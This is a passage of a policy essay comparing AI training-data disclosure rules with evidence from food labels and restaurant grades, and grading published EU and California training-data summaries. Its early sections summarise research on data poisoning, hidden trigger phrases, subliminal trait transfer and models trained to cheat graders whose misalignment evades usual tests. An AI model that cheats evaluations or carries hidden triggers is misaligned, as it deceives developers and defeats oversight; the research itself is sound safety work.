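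O'Brien and colleagues suggest how both results can be true. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. A model can be rude without knowing precise facts, and it may have to recognise rudeness to avoid it. If they are right, a rule requiring developers to remove all "harmful" text would help with recipes for pathogens but might be counterproductive for insults. The limit for child abuse images should still be zero, because possessing them is a crime regardless of their effect on the model.

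### Models trained on other models

Researchers have also disagreed about how much synthetic data does harm. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorated when each generation trained on text from the one before, which they called model collapse. Rare expressions disappeared first, and eventually the text became nonsense. Keeping 10% of the original human text greatly reduced the damage.

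Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers do not normally throw away their old data. In a simple mathematical model, they compared two policies. If each generation's synthetic data replaces the previous data, errors pile up, and after ten generations the error is ten times what it was after the first. If the synthetic data is added to everything collected before, the error can never exceed

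1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's error. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues then argued that a small fixed share of poor synthetic data could still stop a model from improving, however much data the developer added. These positions are compatible, because "collapse" means runaway decline in one and a ceiling on progress in the other. For a label, the share of synthetic data is therefore not very informative by itself. A buyer would also need to know whether it replaced human text and whether anybody had checked it. The success of Microsoft's Phi-4, which trained largely on synthetic text, suggests that careful selection matters more than the percentage.

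In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a different problem, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to favour a certain animal, such as the panda.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
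3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those numbers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a second student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

The student often picked up the teacher's preference. The effect was strongest when the preference was for a politician rather than an animal. One student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the student with the ordinary teacher. But a classifier the researchers trained to tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, so an inspector who ran the same check on the complete dataset would have passed it.

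The effect is also erratic. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name the animal in question. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. When they retrained the whole model, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the opening instruction that tells a model what it is. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when that instruction matched the one used in training, and in 13% when there was no instruction.

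That explanation may be too narrow. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, did transfer a trait by retraining a whole model, although in most runs it vanished as training continued. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more serious traits can also transfer. Students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer task tried to cheat in 58% of their own attempts, though in every experiment the traits were weaker in the student than in the teacher. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly when that student teaches the next. The original experiments needed a teacher and student that started as the same model, so the risk is greatest for a developer that trains new models on the output of its own earlier ones. Training on text from an unrelated model is less likely to pass on traits.

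### When dilution makes things worse

Clarke and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer mixes suspect data with clean data. A teacher model that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary model had written for other users. A new student trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time, and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect, so the clean data caused it.

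The explanation is a matter of elimination. In the suspect data, the German teacher's influence always appears together with both the number task and the name Michael, so training cannot separate them, and it tends to attach the trait to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the trait. That leaves the name. The team expresses this in a formula for the share of the trait that a student picks up:

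*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of suspect examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the suspect ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* stand for how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 suspect lists alone give

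1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

With 100,000 closely matching clean lists, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and *L* rises to 76%. With unrelated clean data, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 3%. The team chose the constants to illustrate the idea, so the close match between 76% and the observed 72% is not a test of the theory.

The same effect occurred without a teacher model. Training one model on examples with outdated bird names from the 1830s, always addressed to Michael, made it answer general questions like a person from the 19th century 8% of the time. Adding examples with current bird names, addressed to other people, raised this to 72%. The effect even occurred in a small program that recognises handwritten digits.

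Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clean data, as one would expect, weakened planted traits or made no difference, and in their own experiments general instruction data mostly had little effect. They tested two small language models, almost always with LoRA, and did not test pretraining. Still, the result suggests that a developer who buys two datasets, each of which passed its own test, cannot be sure the combination is safe. Food businesses commonly rely on this kind of separate testing, and a baker who buys certified flour and certified butter can expect the cake to be safe unless something goes wrong in the bakery.

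### Testing the finished model

These findings strengthen the case for testing models instead of regulating their training data. If nobody can predict a model's behavior from its training data, limits on that data will ban some harmless mixtures and allow some harmful ones. Li and colleagues argue that developers should judge pretraining and later training together, by the resulting model. A limit on toxic text in pretraining data could have ruled out the models that were easiest to correct in their experiments. Testing the finished model also captures the effects of later training, which removed most of the planted opinions from the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested.

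A test finds only what the tester looks for. Dairies that measured nitrogen had no reason to look for melamine. The models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues wrote normal text until a prompt contained the trigger phrase, and a tester can't try every phrase, since a vocabulary of just 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences.

A test on the right subject can still measure something other than knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on their multiple-choice biology test would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, because otherwise a model that knew no biology might have looked dangerous.

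In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, neither testing the dataset by itself nor testing the finished model in the usual way would have been enough. The team trained a model on examples of cheating on a task, together with an instruction saying that its only goal was to pass the grading program. Developers use such instructions as a safeguard, hoping that the model will connect cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. The team then asked general questions and counted answers that another model judged to be misaligned, or contrary to what a developer would want. The rate was 4.3% before this training and only 6.7% after training on the cheating examples alone, so an inspector who tested just that dataset would have seen little cause for alarm. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of a mixture with ordinary ones, the rate reached 15.7% under the special instruction.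 It was only 4.5% under a normal instruction, so an inspector who used the usual tests on the finished model would have missed the problem.

A tester who knew what was in the data would have had a better chance of detecting the misalignment. When the researchers used an instruction that resembled the one in the training data but did not mention cheating, the misaligned share was 9.5%, roughly twice the normal rate. Someone with a list of the sources and instructions used in training could write test questions in the style of each, without having to guess a secret phrase. Requiring such a list would be worthwhile even if a regulator set no limits on the data, provided the list showed which parts of the data differed from the rest.

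## Studies of food labels: what disclosure changes

A list of training sources would help someone test a model. Disclosure laws usually have the larger aim of improving the product, which a label can do in two ways. Shoppers may read it and buy something else, or manufacturers may change the recipe to avoid an unflattering label. A better recipe also helps people who never read labels, and most chatbot users would probably never read one about training data.

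### Changing what people buy

In theory, sellers should disclose without a law, through a process economists call unraveling. The maker of the leanest salad dressing gains by printing the fat content on the label. Shoppers then assume that unlabelled dressings are fattier than average, so the maker of the next leanest prints its figure too, and so on until only the fattiest dressing is unlabelled.

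Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, tested the theory with American supermarket sales of salad dressing from before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Before the change, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the others did not, as the theory predicts. But the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, and shoppers had evidently not guessed which were the worst, because sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels were compulsory. The study covered only one product, at a time when low-fat food was fashionable, so shoppers may have cared about the label more than usual.

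Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of food labels in 2019 and found that labels reduced calorie intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6% on average. The effect also depends on the label's design. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a review of 156 studies by Song and colleagues, reported odds ratios for choosing a healthier product of 3.61 with nutrient warnings and 1.5 with traffic-light colours. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, these ratios imply that 78% would with a warning and 60% with traffic lights. Less is known about how long the effect lasts. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies*, a forecast for England, assumed that the effect stays constant because there was no evidence either way.

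Chile provides the best evidence from real shops. Since June 2016, packaged food there has had to carry a warning on the front for each limit it exceeds. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied breakfast cereals, about 60% of which received at least one warning. They followed the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina to estimate the sugar and calories in each cereal without seeing any warnings.

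Warnings caused only a small, temporary drop in demand for cereals that people already knew were sugary or high in calories. Demand for cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy fell by 40% relative to unlabelled ones, and stayed down. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, found that sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% relative to unlabelled ones. Sales of labelled soft drinks fell by only 10%, probably because people already knew which drinks were sugary. Shoppers switched between cereals but hardly ever between types of food.

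### Changing what firms make

Many Chilean manufacturers changed their recipes to get just below the limits. The sugar content of cereals fell by 11.5%. Manufacturers reformulated nearly all the yogurts that would have needed a warning, but only 5% of the biscuits that would have needed one. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but biscuits also need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. Unlabelled cereals also became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones.

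In the 2023 study's model of the cereal market, the benefit to shoppers was worth 1.1% of their spending on cereal if manufacturers changed nothing, and 1.8% if they could change prices and recipes. Across all food, the sugar Walmart customers bought per dollar fell 9%, from 27.3 grams to 24.9. The labels may not have caused the whole fall, because the same law banned schools from selling labelled food and companies from advertising it to children.

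Trans fat is the main American example. Trans fat, which manufacturers made by partially hydrogenating vegetable oil, raises the risk of heart disease. Food labels have had to state the amount since 2006. The FDA estimated that Americans' intake fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, largely because companies changed their recipes. Lawsuits, bad publicity and New York City's ban on trans fat in restaurants also pushed them to change. Manufacturers could round anything under half a gram per serving down to zero, so someone who ate four servings of a "zero" biscuit could consume more than a gram and a half. In 2015 the FDA ruled that partially hydrogenated oils were not "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), which amounted to a ban.

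In Shangguan's review, labels reduced sodium in products by 9% and trans fat by 64%, although only three studies measured trans fat. Labels had no significant effect on calories or saturated fat. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023) reviewed 39 articles and found that front labels with an intuitive message led to reformulation, while numbers without guidance did not reduce unhealthy nutrients. Compulsory labels had larger and more consistent effects than voluntary ones. The trans fat label was only a number on the back of the packet, but shoppers had learned from the news that any number above zero was bad.

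Frohlich wrote in Time that the greatest effect of America's nutrition panel may have been to change recipes, but that manufacturers often replaced one unhealthy ingredient with another. Large companies were better placed to respond to the panel, according to *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

For years, the most influential evidence that disclosure protects health came from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998, but each city in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory.

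Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. They also found that restaurants with an A began to earn about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene had previously made no difference to revenue. The fall in admissions mattered most, because inspectors might have raised scores just by becoming more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away.

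Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, then adopted restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that people had cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates they identified. The researchers had believed the finding too, but while planning a trial near Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuate so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. They wondered why the Los Angeles result had been so clear.

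They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added cases that doctors and laboratories had reported to the state. These records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s. The main source appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. The table shows salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

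| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie used hospital data that began in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not reached. Ho and colleagues applied the same model to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found a fall of about the same size as the one in Los Angeles.

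The model also had a mathematical flaw. It was meant to compare the change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the change elsewhere, then subtract the same comparison for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. But it used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison counties. In the rest of the south, admissions for foodborne illness had fallen while those for other digestive disorders had risen, so the average trend matched neither. The next table shows the calculation with the southern counties as the comparison. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions, and the last row was calculated from unrounded numbers.

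| | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness, Los Angeles minus the rest of the south | −0.20 − (−0.05) = −0.15 | −0.19 − (−0.19) = 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders, Los Angeles minus the rest of the south | 0.09 − (−0.05) = 0.14 | 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01 |
| Estimated effect of grades (first row minus second) | −0.28 | 0.02 |

The original formula implies that grades cut admissions by about 24%, and the corrected one implies no benefit. But when the team corrected only the formula, admissions in Los Angeles still fell by about 14% to 18% relative to the entire rest of the state. The effect disappeared when the team also allowed for the outbreak.

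In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen relative to northern and central California, but agreed that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the benefits of the grades might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers 55,000 square miles and that any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles. Instead, the model showed an equal fall throughout the south in the first quarter of 1998. Jin and Leslie's original data make an immediate effect even less likely, because on a typical day in that quarter about 85% of Los Angeles restaurants had no grade card, as inspectors had not yet reached them.

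The critics make the stronger argument, but they did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners may well have preferred restaurants with an A grade without becoming any less likely to fall ill.

The Seattle trial directly tested whether restaurant grades affect health. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, had King County introduce grades in four areas in random order. They found no appreciable effect on illness. A separate team of inspectors, who issued no grades or reports, observed restaurants for 18 months and saw no improvement in food handling. The regular inspectors may have cited fewer serious violations for the same practices. The one possible benefit was an increase in public reports of suspected food poisoning. With only four areas, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

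Some evidence still favours grades. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes a study that found this effect. It also reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began, but lenient inspectors could also explain that increase. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, had already found evidence of such grade inflation.

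The Los Angeles finding is also still cited despite its refutation. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a guide for local policymakers, credits the county's grades with a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions. That figure comes from a 2005 paper by Simon, Leslie and colleagues, which Ho's team says has the same two faults.

### Unchecked labels and added sesame

US regulators have done little to police nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues cite a 2015 article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, who reported that the FDA tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Compulsory labels were new in 1994, so inexperience may explain some of the errors, but without further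 sampling it is hard to know whether accuracy improved. Laboratories can easily measure vitamin C, so the obstacle to checking labels was money and priorities.

Competitors can sometimes challenge a label in court. POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later.

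Requiring accurate labels can also make things worse. Since January 2023, American food companies have had to declare sesame as an allergen. Sesame seeds stick to equipment, so a bakery that makes both seeded and plain buns would have to clean very thoroughly to keep traces out of the plain ones. The law penalised undeclared sesame, but declaring it cost almost nothing, so some companies added a little sesame flour to everything and declared it. This was legal and the labels were correct, but people with a sesame allergy could no longer eat bread that had been safe for them.

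Similarly, if the law penalises only omissions, a developer's safest course is to declare that every dataset may contain personal data and copyrighted works. Shen and colleagues expect some companies to list thousands of sources in no useful order, or to write only "publicly available online content".

### Testing training-data labels against the food evidence

Successful food labels reported something measurable in a standard format, and someone could check them. Shoppers could buy a substitute, and companies could change the recipe. Training-data labels only partly meet these conditions.

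Developers can count the tokens in their training data and calculate the share that comes from each source or from other models. A shopper can assume that less trans fat is better, but a larger share of synthetic or even toxic text sometimes produces a better model. A warning on every model with more than 10% synthetic data would have appeared on Microsoft's Phi-4. Labels can therefore describe training data, but in most cases they can't show whether it is good or bad as simply as the labels that made Chilean companies change their recipes. A summary also suits some purposes better than others. According to Shen and colleagues, an author needs to be able to look up a particular book, and someone checking whether the data is representative needs a large random sample.

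The EU has a common template for its summaries, but California does not prescribe a format. Shen and colleagues compare this with the state's earlier privacy notices, which also had no prescribed format and which a critic called "functionally useless".

In Chile, 59% of spending went on types of food in which virtually every product had a warning or virtually none did, so the warnings could not help people choose between similar products. Users of general-purpose chatbots also have few substitutes, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can, and nearly all their models would carry the same warnings about copyright and personal data. Image generators offer more choice, since a customer who objects to scraped pictures can use Adobe's Firefly.

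Whether developers can change their training data depends on what they would have to remove. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on hazardous biology with little extra compute, so removing it is like reducing the sugar in yogurt. Copyrighted books and journalism seem harder to do without, like the sugar in biscuits, since the models that EleutherAI's group trained on openly licensed text lagged behind commercial ones. Developers also can't easily remove data from a finished model, so a label mainly affects the next one.

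Checking is the hardest condition to meet. American regulators stopped sampling vitamins even though the test was easy, and outsiders have no comparable test for most statements about training data.

The food comparison also fails because the harm falls on different people. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff point out in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels are usually better at informing buyers than at preventing harm to others. A trans fat label tells buyers about a risk to their own arteries. But training a chatbot on pirated books harms the books' authors, while the chatbot's users may get better answers, so even a perfectly accurate label gives those users little selfish reason to switch.

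### Readers other than users

A third party may be able to use information that ordinary users ignore. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested this with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, which showed the city's existing hygiene scores where people were choosing a restaurant. This reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An explicit alert about the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

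Business customers have more reason than individuals to read a training-data summary. A bank that uses a model to assess loans can face discrimination claims, and it buys enough to demand answers and written guarantees. But since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others have promised to cover many of their business customers' costs if a copyright owner sues over a model's output. A customer with such a promise has less reason to ask where the books in the training data came from. The developer bears more of the risk, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it doesn't need a summary to know what is in its own data.

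Insurers could charge developers more for risky data, as they charge more to insure a wooden house. To do so they need a record of losses, and the Anthropic settlement provides a first figure of about $3,000 per book. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 pirated books could owe $300 million. Insurers can also ask questions in confidence, which a developer may answer more frankly than it would in public. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies, which suggests that they did not yet know how to price them.

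Journalists can make a long technical list useful to the people it affects. Reisner could identify the titles in Books3 because the dataset was available to examine, and *The Atlantic* then published a search tool so that authors could look up their own books. Other reporters could start from a summary that named the main websites and book collections, but not from one that mentioned only "publicly available online content."

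## Audits of published training-data summaries

Developers have published a growing number of training-data summaries since 2025, and researchers in Dublin have graded 64 of them. Small developers, many of whom give their models away, have received most of the best grades. The companies behind the best-known chatbots have filled in most of the EU's form but have not named the websites they scraped.

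### The EU form

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model, including free and open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must complete. It followed a consultation that received more than 430 responses.

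| Section | What the developer must provide | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Names of developer and model, launch date, types of data, languages, latest collection date, and size within one of three ranges | Exact size |
| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset | Names of smaller datasets |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed any data, and of what type; names of other private datasets if these are publicly known | Names of licensors |
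| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers used, how they behave, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount scraped | Other domains and individual works |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which services | Amounts |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Amounts |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description in words | Amounts |
| 3. Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | Details of its internal methods |

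The form's size ranges are very wide. For text, developers choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so one dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of another. The form also has no field for the proportions of the mixture. American food labels omit the quantity of each ingredient too, but they list the ingredients in order of weight.

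A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text could omit the name of any dataset of up to 300 billion tokens. Books3, the pirated collection that Reisner examined, contained about 170,000 books. At roughly 100,000 tokens each, that is 17 billion tokens, far below the threshold.

The list of domains is also incomplete, because it covers only websites that the developer scraped or had someone scrape on its behalf. Common Crawl, a non-profit's free copy of much of the web, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that gets all its web text from there can name Common Crawl and list no websites.

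The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to gain time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

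In the deterrence rule, *F* is therefore large, while *p* depends on the offence. Anyone can see an empty box, but the AI Office does not plan to check whether particular works were in the data, so a false answer is much less likely to be detected than a missing one.

### California's twelve items

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that includes:

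1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
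9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

Half of these items ask only "whether", so a developer can answer most of them with a yes.

Shen and colleagues traced how the bill became less strict after it was introduced in January 2024. Supporters on the Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not choose sensibly between AI products without knowing about their training data. The state's labour federation wanted workers to know what data had been used to train software that might judge their performance. Opponents objected to the bill's vague definitions and feared it would expose trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", accepted ranges instead of exact numbers, added exemptions for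 uses such as flying aircraft, and limited the bill to generative AI.

They also named no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general can probably sue under California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same law only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. Shen and colleagues think developers may rationally choose to risk such lawsuits rather than hand evidence to copyright owners.

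The first summaries may have served as models for later ones. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a memo from the law firm Goodwin, reports that many developers seemed to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their summaries and would probably base their own on those.

### The proposal to identify copyrighted works

A second Californian bill, *Assembly Bill No. 412* (California Legislature, 2025), covers only copyrighted material but would require more detail. Assembly member Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, and it had been amended four times by late April. Developers would have to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and answer owners who asked about their own works.

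The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that small developers could not realistically comply. Copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work, most owners never register it, and no complete database exists. This is a strong argument against requiring a full list of owners for a web crawl, though such a list is feasible for books, as the Anthropic settlement shows. The argument is weaker against requiring developers to answer questions about particular works, because the person asking supplies the title or file and the developer only has to search for it. But a plain text search could still miss garbled copies like those that Liu and colleagues made.

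The Assembly passed the bill in June 2025. In July, Bauer-Kahan held it over in the Senate until 2026, the last year of the legislative session.

### Grading the EU summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the form down into 242 checks to judge whether summaries met the EU's aims. For example, it checks for the developer's name and contact details separately. Each check earns 1 point, half a point or nothing, weighted by its importance. The paper averages the results into one score for transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

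An audit in January 2026 found only four documents that developers had published as training-data summaries. It also included a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, because it looked similar to the summary form.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
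| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But the low grade is somewhat unfair, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in 2024 and did not have to publish a summary until August 2027.

OpenAI, Google and other leading developers had published nothing in the EU's format. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argued that if small teams could complete the form, rich companies could too. Maynard, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, argues more charitably that most of the missing summaries were for older models and not yet due. That does not excuse the three developers that Open Future criticised in December 2025,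 in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, for releasing new models with only brief descriptions of the data. All three had nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

The comparison with small teams is also weaker than it looks. Apertus and SmolLM3 were trained on public datasets, so their developers had no scraped websites to list. Bria AI used only licensed data. The form requires very little detail about such data, so Bria AI could earn an A for usefulness without naming any licensors.

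The scores measure how well developers filled in the form, and nobody compared the answers with the data. An answer marked "correct" may therefore be little more than plausible, and a developer that invented a tidy list of sources might score well. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but the second researcher had seen the first's scores. The method, as described, weights each section equally, so a summary with no marks for scraped data and full marks elsewhere would average 87.5%, about the same as Bria's.

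### The count after enforcement began

Many more summaries appeared as the enforcement date approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by 7 August and graded 38 of them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its researchers thought another 20 models should have had one. Most transparency grades were C, and most usefulness grades were between C− and D.

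The lab had trouble finding the summaries. It came across the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral partly by accident, and found OpenAI's through a general help page on the AI Act. No developer had listed the websites it scraped. Most named Common Crawl but not the specific crawl they had used. Common Crawl publishes a searchable index of each crawl, so naming the crawl would have let site owners check whether it included their pages. None of the summaries mentioned the sources at issue in copyright lawsuits.

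The lab has since found more. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table, lists 80 summaries, of which it has graded 64:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI received no grade above C+. Adobe's Firefly got a B+ for usefulness. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The table now also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

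The rise from 39 to 80 exaggerates the progress because some developers publish a separate summary for each version of a model. Microsoft published 12 of the 16 summaries that the lab has yet to grade, including several for old Phi models. The lab now thinks that 46 models lack a summary, but calls this finding preliminary. The right number is partly a legal question, because the EU lets one summary cover several models if its contents apply equally to all of them. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

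Developers have become less open since 2024, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including data, computing power and use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The researchers had revised their questions and added companies since 2024, so the 18-point fall may partly reflect those changes.

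### What developers wrote

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all twelve items, for every system the company offers in the state, in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, users, human trainers and "data that we partner with third parties to access" among the sources of the training data, and states that the data "may" include copyrighted works and personal information.

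Google's statement is similarly short and covers everything from its advertising tools to YouTube. Shen and colleagues quote Google's admission that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". They found Anthropic's California filing the most detailed of the three. It gives some information on how the company acquired and processed data, but they judged it still too general for anyone to act on. Model Republic's newsletter article *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that detection software rated the filing as entirely written by AI and that the filing's title still contained the word "draft". An AI-written summary can be accurate, but these findings don't suggest that Anthropic took great care over this one.

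Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, a separate page about privacy, mentions "physical texts" among the sources of training data, which presumably means the printed books that the company bought and scanned. This is an unusually candid description of the type of material, but an author would still need the titles. The AI Accountability Lab criticised Anthropic's EU summaries for stating that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open when the company collected the rest.

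OpenAI discloses more on the EU form than it does under California's law. The seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier OpenAI models that produced synthetic data. But in the field for the top 10% of domain names, OpenAI described kinds of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". The form offers only "yes" and "no" for whether the company had signed licensing agreements, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "other".

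OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on users' interactions with the model. This is probably accurate, because the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra. In its next answer, OpenAI explains that it may train on ChatGPT conversations, which is what most readers would have wanted to know.

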